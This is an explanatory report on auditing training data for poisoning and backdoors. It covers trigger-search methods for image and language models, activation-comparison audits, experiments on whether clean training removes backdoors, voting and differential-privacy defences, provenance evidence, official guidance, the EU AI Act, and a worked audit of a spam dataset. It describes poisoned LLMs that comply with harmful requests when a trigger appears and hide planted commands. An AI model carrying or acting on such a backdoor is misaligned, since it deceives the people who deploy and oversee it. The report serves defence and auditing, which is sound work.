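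This reasoning assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same in every image and works on images of every class, and that most classes have no backdoor. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that such methods fail when the trigger changes the whole image's style. The search can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a pattern that made a model predict "airplane" because the pattern looked like an aeroplane. The paper also notes that the search sometimes gets stuck and misses the small patches it was designed to find.

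Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly and measure whether the change helped, but it cannot make a slight change to a word. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible tokens at about 30,000, which allows 27 trillion three-token phrases. The search also has to exclude ordinary words that push a model towards a particular answer without any backdoor, such as "excellent", which makes a review look positive.

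Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce entire poisoned records, including the trigger.
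2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model should pay little attention to the piece while processing the prompt, its range of likely answers should narrow, and those answers should differ from its usual ones.

The reconstructed trigger does not have to be exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. Alternative trigger words also worked, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

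According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. AI News, a trade publication, reports no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

The scanner depends on a fixed trigger and on the model having memorised poisoned records, and neither is certain. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors responded to the meaning of a prompt rather than to an exact phrase.

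A buyer who still has the training data could skip the extraction step and take recurring phrases from the suspect records. Testing 500 phrases on 20 prompts each would mean generating 10,000 answers, a small job compared with training a model. This method would not depend on the model having memorised the data, but it would still miss a trigger that has no fixed wording.

Other methods search for a trigger without relying on memorised records. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its method greatly outperformed earlier ones, especially on a three-token trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the method on backdoors that make answers longer. Across four models and two datasets, the method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 out of 30 runs, compared with 7 to 19 for a rival method. Both methods recovered a one-token trigger every time. Short phrases like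 these are much easier to search for than triggers based on a topic or a situation.

### Comparing models

Retraining without the suspect supplier's data, described earlier as a test for skewed samples, can also help detect backdoors. However, the original and retrained models may answer ordinary questions almost identically, so auditors may have to compare the models' internals.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far the parameters of poisoned models and their controls had moved from a shared starting point. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had moved 2.2 times as far as its control, and the 8-billion-parameter model 1.46 times as far. The difference remained when they compared models after equal amounts of training. However, harmless records on an unfamiliar subject might also move the parameters further than usual, so a large movement is a reason to examine the data but does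 not prove there is a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method can point to the prompts that set off the hidden behaviour. It starts with a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. On roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, the auditor trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The ordinary prompts should not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then scores other prompts by how much the two models still differ:

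s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and reference models at layer l for prompt x.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order, the rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for random rankings. With a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, prompts containing the trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations.

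An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to rely on prompts that resemble it. These stood out by between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations, so some would be almost impossible to notice. The researchers had also added by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. That assumption seems reasonable for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not for an arbitrary string of characters.

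### Questioning the model

An auditor can also have a program ask the model thousands of questions. The auditing agents described earlier detected harmful fine-tuning far more often when they could question and test the model than when they could only inspect its data. Direct questions often exposed the preferences that Phantom Transfer planted.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a model to look for its own backdoor. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, gives the model a request that it should refuse, and asks it to propose triggers that might make it comply. The auditor can test each proposal on the model without having to trust the model's explanation. If the model proposes no working trigger, that is only weak evidence that it is clean. SilentCall's models behaved normally in almost every conversation without the trigger and never mentioned the hidden command, even when they issued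 it.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Clean data in a later stage of training might undo poison from an earlier one. Experiments disagree about how often this happens.

The most encouraging result is that later training on clean preference data can suppress a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or about 90 records, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. After training on clean preference data, either with DPO or with a separate scoring model, the attack's success rate was close to zero in every model.

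Sanderson and colleagues argue that the clean preference training had only deactivated the backdoor. In one experiment, poisoning 5% of the scoring model's preference data had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning. It revived the backdoor in the larger models with poisoned fine-tuning, so some trace of the first attack must have survived in them. The smallest model resisted even the combined attack.

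The evidence that a trace survives is weaker with DPO. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate in the smallest model, but poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. In another test, a round of clean DPO before training with the scoring model prevented the poisoned preferences from reviving the backdoor. Clean training may therefore have removed more of the backdoor in some cases than in others.

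Continued pretraining on clean text had a slower effect. Souly and colleagues planted the English-to-German backdoor in three models, using different arrangements of poisoned data, and then continued pretraining for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors started with a success rate near 100% and weakened at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

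Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested how much knowing the trigger helps in removing a backdoor. The backdoor made models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters reply with a fixed hostile sentence. When half of the clean training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none did, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

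| Experiment | Clean training after the attack | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Preferences for safer answers to harmful requests | Success close to zero, but later poison could revive it |
| Souly and colleagues | More pretraining text | Weakened slowly |
| Canale | Harmless prompts without the trigger | Survived at four of five sizes |
| Canale | Harmless prompts, half with the trigger | Removed by 128 to 256 examples |
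| Hu and colleagues | Three stages of training as an agent | Worked on up to 92.7% of requests |

The cat and dog classifier from earlier suggests why training on the trigger matters so much. Training on correctly labelled photographs of dogs with white squares would lower the weight b, while training on photographs without the square would leave it unchanged. In a real network, ordinary records share parameters with the backdoor, so the backdoor may fade even if nobody trains on the trigger.

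Sanderson and colleagues' clean data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor was meant to override, even though the data never contained the trigger. The trigger was also an ordinary English sentence, so the model probably processed a request containing it much like any other harmful request. Hu and colleagues' clean training, by contrast, never contradicted the planted rule.

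Canale's result partly reflects the experiment's design. The backdoor was in a small set of added parameters that stayed frozen during the clean training, so the training could counteract the backdoor but not change the parameters that held it. A developer who trains the whole model might do better. None of these studies varied the planted behaviour, the stage of the attack and the type of clean training one at a time, so they do not show which difference matters most.

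Bullwinkel and colleagues describe earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A buyer should therefore check the data even if a later stage of training will use clean data. If an audit finds the trigger, the buyer can remove the records that contain it and retrain, or use the trigger in corrective training as Canale did.

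### Limiting what a few records can do

Some training methods limit the effect of poisoned records without detecting them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training set into separate groups, trains one submodel on each and decides every answer by a vote among the submodels. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based only on that record's content, so adding or removing a record affects only one submodel.

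Suppose 100 submodels vote 70 to 30 that a message is spam. An attacker who inserts or removes j records can change at most j votes, so the worst possible result is

(70 − j) to (30 + j).

With 19 records, the vote is still 51 to 49, but 20 could produce a tie. The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including attacks not yet invented. Altering an existing record counts as one removal and one insertion and may affect two groups, so the same vote is safe against only nine alterations.

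This protects against a few bad records but not against a large supplier. A supplier that provides 3% of a million-record dataset controls 30,000 records. The rule would put about 300 of them in each group of 10,000, so all 100 submodels would have the same 3% poisoning rate as a single model trained on everything. Several of the fine-tuning backdoors described earlier needed fewer than 300 records.

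Even 250 poisoned records would reach about 92 of the 100 groups, far more than the guarantee covers. The attack might still fail, since two or three records per group may be too few to plant a backdoor, but the vote would no longer guarantee that it fails. For a 70% majority to withstand 250 insertions, the buyer would need more than 1,250 submodels, each trained on fewer than 800 records.

Submodels trained on smaller groups are less accurate. With 50 submodels on CIFAR-10, each trained on about 1,000 images, Levine and Feizi's method was about 70% accurate, while ordinary networks trained on the full set are over 90% accurate. For half of the test images, the guarantee covered up to nine inserted images. On handwritten digits, which a model can learn from far fewer examples, it covered more than 500. The method also has to run every submodel for each answer. Voting is simpler for labels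 than for free text.

A buyer could instead assign each supplier's entire contribution to a single group. A dishonest supplier would then control only one vote, however many records it provided. But this requires many independent suppliers, and it works badly if only one of them covers a particular subgroup, because submodels trained on little data from that subgroup would outvote the one trained on that supplier's records.

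Differential privacy, a technique developed to protect the people described in a dataset, also limits the influence of each record. During training, the developer caps each record's effect on an update and adds random noise. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. For k records, the limit is e^(kε).

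If ε is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a certain harmful model, ten poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 0.27%. With 100 poisoned records, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer provides any protection. The noise also reduces accuracy, often most for small subgroups, because the model has only a few records of them to learn from.

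## Auditing an inherited dataset from receipt to release

The searches and tests described so far work better if the auditor knows who supplied each record. Provenance is the documented history of where data came from and who changed it. A buyer usually receives only parts of that history, such as a hash, a signature or a written description.

### What provenance documents can prove

Changing a single label in a file changes its cryptographic hash, the fingerprint introduced earlier, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the buyer's hash of the delivered file matches the one the supplier published, the buyer has the file the supplier hashed.

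If an employee of the supplier flips 500 labels before the supplier computes the dataset's hash, the buyer's copy will still match that hash, wrong labels included. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that a hash check "only verifies integrity against the source".

| Evidence | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The data have not changed since somebody computed the hash | Whether the data were honest at that point |
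| Valid digital signature | The holder of a particular secret key approved this exact version | Whether the signer checked the records |
| Dataset description | What the supplier states about collection and labelling | Whether the statements are true |
| Machine-learning bill of materials | Which datasets, models and software the supplier lists as components | Whether the list is complete and the components are sound |

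A hash on the same web page as the data gives little protection against an intruder, who could replace both. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a secret key. The NSA recommends that suppliers sign the original data and that anyone who later revises the data sign the new version. It also recommends logging changes in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not edit old ones. The ledger would show whose key signed a label change made after the first signature, but it would not reveal labels that were already wrong by then.

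A dataset description is most useful to an auditor as a list of claims to test. A supplier that claims three people labelled every record should be able to produce three labels for each. If the description gives June as the end of collection, the file should contain nothing collected later. The NSA treats a missing description as a security risk in itself, because buyers can misinterpret data if they don't know how the supplier collected it.

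A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies already use them, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to "require and maintain" one for AI. The Centre does not specify what the document must contain, and it describes formats designed for AI as still emerging. If a dataset proves bad, even a simple list can help identify which products used it.

Photographs may also come with content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. These credentials do not establish that the content is true. A photograph with valid credentials can still have the wrong label, since the label is usually in a separate file.

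### When the history is lost

An organisation may inherit a dataset from an abandoned project or a company it has bought, with nobody left to ask. It should hash the files at once so it can at least detect later changes. It can then look for a public version to compare them with. Suppose a folder of 40,000 photographs resembles a public collection whose maintainer published a hash for each image. If 38,900 match, those images are identical to the public ones, and the auditor can concentrate on the other 1,100. The labels need a separate comparison because image hashes do not cover them.

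If no public version exists, the auditor can sort the records into rough groups by file date, format, web domain or repeated wording, and treat each group as if it came from a separate supplier. The groups may be wrong, and a careful manipulator could have changed the dates. The NSA suggests filling in missing metadata from reference data and trusted third parties. This might restore a record's language or location, but not the name of the person who changed its label.

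The NSA recommends relying on consensus for web-crawled data, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But this rule also discards anything that appears only once, which could include much of the data about a small subgroup. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check them properly.

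Sometimes the simplest solution is to keep the records and replace all the labels. This removes any flipped labels, but it doesn't remove triggers in the records themselves or fill gaps in the sample.

### What official guidance asks

The NSA and its partner agencies issued their information sheet in May 2025. The Australian guidance dates from October 2025, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined in revising it in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists data quarantine and testing among the main additions. Both the information sheet and the Australian guidance are advisory.

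| Provision on third-party data | Source | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking data in, verify "as much as possible" that they contain nothing malicious or inaccurate | NSA | No method or threshold |
| Sign the dataset "at time of ingestion" | NSA | Specific |
| Check hashes when downloading and discard data that fail | NSA | Specific |
| "Strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that they are "free from known compromised data" | NSA | Optional, and no tests required |
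| If the database's certificate fails a check before training, "abort the training" and audit the database | NSA | Specific |
| Keep outside data on "dedicated isolated systems" and scan for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Specific about storage, but not about scanning |
| Move data to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security" | Australian Cyber Security Centre | The level is undefined |

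The guidance is precise about how to handle files but vague about how to judge their contents. Neither document gives a sample size, an acceptable rate of wrong labels or a method for finding triggers. The NSA acknowledges part of this problem, calling the filtering of web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor". The advice could be more precise for a dataset of 100,000 labelled records, because the fault rate that the buyer wants to rule out determines how many records to review.

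The proposed certificate is weak because a supplier that has never looked for poison can truthfully state that it knows of none. The NSA's better suggestion, elsewhere in the same document, is that dataset curators describe their filtering methods and provide test results.

The NSA says that organisations should not store suspicious data, but a buyer who deletes it loses the evidence needed to question the supplier or to test what a model learned from it. Keeping a sealed copy in quarantine is safer. The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This should help with wrong labels on ordinary inputs, as in the "prize" example. It is unreliable against triggers, because clean data may not dilute them and may even strengthen them, as the experiments on poisoning rates showed.

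According to the Australian guidance, joint reporting has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. The guidance names no dataset or victim, so this statement adds little to the public record of incidents.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on training data for high-risk systems, such as those used for biometric identification or for assessing people's creditworthiness. A spam filter would not normally count as high-risk.

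The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must have suitable practices for documenting where data came from, labelling and cleaning it, examining it for harmful bias and identifying gaps. These duties apply to both accidental and deliberate errors, so they cover wrong labels and skewed samples even if nobody can prove manipulation.

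Article 15 names data poisoning. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection company, high-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The article probably covers a dishonest supplier, since a contract to provide data presumably doesn't authorise the supplier to poison them. The article matters most for clean-label triggers, because a dataset that contains them can be representative and correctly labelled.

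Neither article applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, set these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, under Annex I.

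Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. As of October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard for how many wrong labels are acceptable or how thoroughly to search for triggers.

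Once the high-risk rules apply, developers will also need written agreements with companies that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for these systems. The agreements must specify the information and access the developer needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Labelling looks like a service, but the text does not mention datasets, and it is unclear whether a dataset counts as a component. Suppliers that publish such tools or components under free and open-source licences are exempt, so the duty may not cover many public datasets.

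Under the amendment, the AI Act also treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The data requirements of Article 10 still apply.

The amended Act already helps auditors by letting more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a particular group's records are missing or mislabelled.

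### A worked audit of 100,000 records

Suppose a company buys 100,000 emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate" to train a filter. Supplier A provides 50,000, supplier B 30,000 and supplier C 20,000. Before the purchased emails arrive, the company draws 2,000 emails at random from its own archive, and two employees label each one independently. At a minute per label, the labelling takes about 67 hours in total. The company will use these trusted emails to check for skew and to test models, but never to train them.

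The company also writes down its decision rules in advance, so that it cannot adjust them to keep data it has already paid for. It will correct any cluster of wrong labels, whatever the cause. It will exclude records produced by any process that an unidentified person could have manipulated, unless excluding them would lower accuracy by more than half a percentage point or leave a subgroup without data.

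At intake, the company hashes every file and compares the hashes with those the suppliers sent separately. It checks the number of records, the dates and the labelling rules against each supplier's description. Supplier C has left out the labellers' identities, so the company asks for them before continuing.

**Quarantine.** The original files go into read-only storage on an isolated system, where a scanner checks attachments for malware. The auditors work on a copy. Nobody may add the emails to other datasets or train a product on them until the audit ends.

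The auditors count records and labels by supplier, labeller and date. They find 1,200 emails in both A's and B's files, so these suppliers must share a source. The labels differ in 30 of the 1,200 pairs, so at least 30 labels are wrong. The company keeps one copy of each email and corrects its label where needed. One of B's labellers handled 3,000 emails, all in Spanish, and marked 75% of them as spam, far above the average.

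**Random review.** Two employees share a random sample of 300 emails from each supplier. They label the emails without seeing the existing labels, which might influence their judgment. Labelling all 900 emails takes 15 hours.

| Supplier | Records | Share labelled spam | Wrong labels in 300 | Likely rate of wrong labels (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 41% | 0 | Up to 1.0% |
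| B | 30,000 | 40% | 6 | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| C | 20,000 | 38% | 7 | 1.1% to 4.7% |

The review shows that A's labels are accurate on the whole, but it can't rule out a trigger. 1% of A's file is 500 records, and several of the backdoors described earlier worked with fewer.

**Label and trigger search.** The auditors use a public encoder to rank the labels by how suspicious they look, then read the 500 most suspicious from each supplier and correct the errors. They also list phrases that are unusually common in one supplier's records or nearly always have the same label. This produces 200 phrases, most with an obvious explanation, such as the name of a well-known scam. Reading five emails for each phrase takes about 17 hours. If 30% of the labels for a phrase are wrong, five emails have an 83% chance of including at least one that is mislabelled.

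In C's file, 180 emails end with the footer of an online invoicing service, and all 180 are labelled "legitimate". The same footer appears on 40 emails from A and B, of which 14 are spam. When employees relabel C's 180 emails without seeing the original labels, they find that 54 are spam. The random review was unlikely to reveal this, because a sample of 300 emails from C's file would contain on average 0.8 of those 54.

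**Skew tests.** In the trusted sample, 84 of the 200 Spanish emails (42%) are spam, compared with 75% of the Spanish emails in B's file. The difference is about ten standard errors, which is too large to be chance even though the auditors ran many such tests. B's labels are correct, and its overall share of spam looks normal. B explains that some of its Spanish emails came from a service that people forward suspected spam to.

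The odds of spam are 3 to 1 in B's Spanish emails and 0.72 to 1 in the trusted ones, so B's odds are 4.1 times as high. The company therefore gives each of B's Spanish spam emails a weight of 0.24 in training, which lowers the share of spam to 42%, the same as in the trusted emails. However, the forwarded spam may still differ in kind from the spam the company receives.

### Deciding on an ambiguous finding

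Supplier C says that a program labelled 6,000 of its emails and accepted any message from a trusted service. The program's list of trusted services contained only the invoicing service. This could be an honest mistake, because criminals do send fake invoices through real services. But anyone who wanted fake invoices to reach customers would have made the same entry. C's log shows when the entry was made but not who made it, because that person used a shared account.

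All 180 emails are among the 6,000, as C's explanation predicts. The auditors review another 300 of the 6,000, this time without the footer, and find eight wrong labels, close to C's usual error rate. These results fit both a mistake and a deliberate change.

**Leaving out one supplier at a time.** The company trains a filter on all the data, then one for each supplier with that supplier's data left out, and one with the 180 emails relabelled. It trains each version three times and averages the results. To measure the effect of the footer, the auditors add it to 50 spam emails from the company's archive. Without the footer, the filter trained on all the data delivers three of the 50 to the inbox.

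| Training data | Accuracy on the trusted emails (%) | Spam with the footer delivered (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 95.8 | 44 |
| Without A | 94.9 | 45 |
| Without B | 95.5 | 44 |
| Without C | 95.6 | 7 |
| All suppliers, 180 emails relabelled | 95.9 | 8 |

Overall accuracy gives no reason to suspect C, because removing C changes it by only 0.2 points and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The footer test clearly reveals the problem, but the auditors could run it only because the phrase search had already found the footer. Some effect remains after relabelling because emails with the footer really are more likely than average to be legitimate.

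**Acceptance, partial use or rejection.** The company accepts A's file and uses B's with the adjusted weights. It still does not know whether somebody at C acted deliberately, but its decision rules do not depend on the answer. It keeps the 14,000 emails that C's employees labelled, and the 180 relabelled ones so that the filter learns that the footer can appear on spam. It excludes the other 5,820 emails that went through the program because whoever edited the list might have changed something else, even though the reviewed sample looked normal. Excluding these emails loses little, since even removing all of C's data barely affected accuracy. If they had been the only emails in some language, the company would have relabelled them instead.

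Without the log, the company could not have separated the 6,000 emails from the rest of C's data and would have had to reject all of it. After the company removes 1,200 duplicates and excludes another 5,820 emails, the final dataset has 92,980. The company signs this version, moves it out of quarantine and trains the final filter. Before release, it repeats the footer test and searches the finished filter for other triggers.

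### What to ask of suppliers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put security requirements in contracts and to make sure that suppliers, including indirect ones, report incidents. It does not offer model clauses. The worked audit suggests some terms that a buyer could ask for:

- For each record, the supplier identifies the source, the labeller (under a pseudonym if necessary) and any program that set or changed the label. If several people labelled a record, it provides all of their labels.
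- The supplier provides its labelling rules, a list of subcontractors and a log of changes made through individual accounts.
- The buyer, not the supplier, chooses which records to check and can see the originals.
- The supplier describes how it searched for manipulation and provides the results.
- The supplier reports any problem with a source within a fixed time, such as five working days, even after the contract ends.
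- If a source proves bad, the supplier replaces the data or refunds the price, and pays part of the cost of retraining.

The last term may be the hardest to obtain, because retraining can cost far more than the data. A small buyer may have to settle for the log and the labellers' identities, which a well-run supplier should already have. People who download a free dataset usually have no contract to negotiate, so they depend on what its maintainer published.

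### What to log for later retraining

Evidence against a supplier may emerge months after a model goes into use. To remove the supplier's influence, the organisation needs to know which models used its data and which records to leave out.

An organisation that inherits a dataset should give every record a permanent identifier and store its hash, supplier, labeller, original source and date of arrival. The NSA recommends saving any permanently altered record, such as a cropped image, as a new entry and documenting the change. The organisation should also log which records the audit excluded or relabelled, and why.

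For each training run, the organisation should save the list of record identifiers and their weights, the order of the records, the program version, the settings and the random seed. It can then repeat the run without the suspect records and attribute any large change in the model's behaviour to their removal, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. At about 200 bytes per record, the list for 100,000 records takes up 20 megabytes. The organisation also needs to keep the records themselves, which take up far more space, because it cannot retrain without them.

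The log should also cover models built from other models. If the company used its spam filter to label another dataset, the footer could have affected every model trained on those labels. Replacing the filter would not correct those models.

The trial models are also worth keeping. If C's remaining data later turns out to be bad, the company can switch immediately to the filter trained without C while it prepares a better replacement.

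### Ordering the steps by cost

A small organisation may not have the staff for every step, so the table lists rough costs for the email dataset, starting with the cheapest work.

| Step | Approximate work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the files and check the descriptions | Two hours | Altered files and false or missing information |
| Count records by supplier, labeller and date | Half a day | Unusual suppliers or labellers |
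| Find duplicates | Half a day | Shared sources and conflicting labels |
| Review 100 random records per supplier | Five hours | High rates of wrong labels |
| Search for phrases tied to one label | One day, plus 17 hours of reading | Fixed triggers and clusters of wrong labels |
| Label 2,000 trusted emails twice | 67 hours | Skew, and errors that the supplied data would hide |

If a check of 100 records from a supplier finds no wrong labels, the error rate in the supplier's data is probably below 3%. Finding none in 300 records would lower that limit to 1%, but checking them takes three times as long. The organisation could also begin with 300 trusted emails, each labelled once, which takes five hours. A model's accuracy measured on those emails would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, small enough to reveal a serious failure but not a minor one. Some trusted data are worth having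 even on a tight budget, because the organisation can reuse them for later purchases.

When to retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn depends on how long retraining takes, which varies by model. A simple spam filter may take minutes, so this step could come as soon as the trusted emails are ready. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing models trained on different subsets of the data, but accepts that this may not be practical when the risk is low.

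The EU's 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, but it does not lower the standards their training data must meet.
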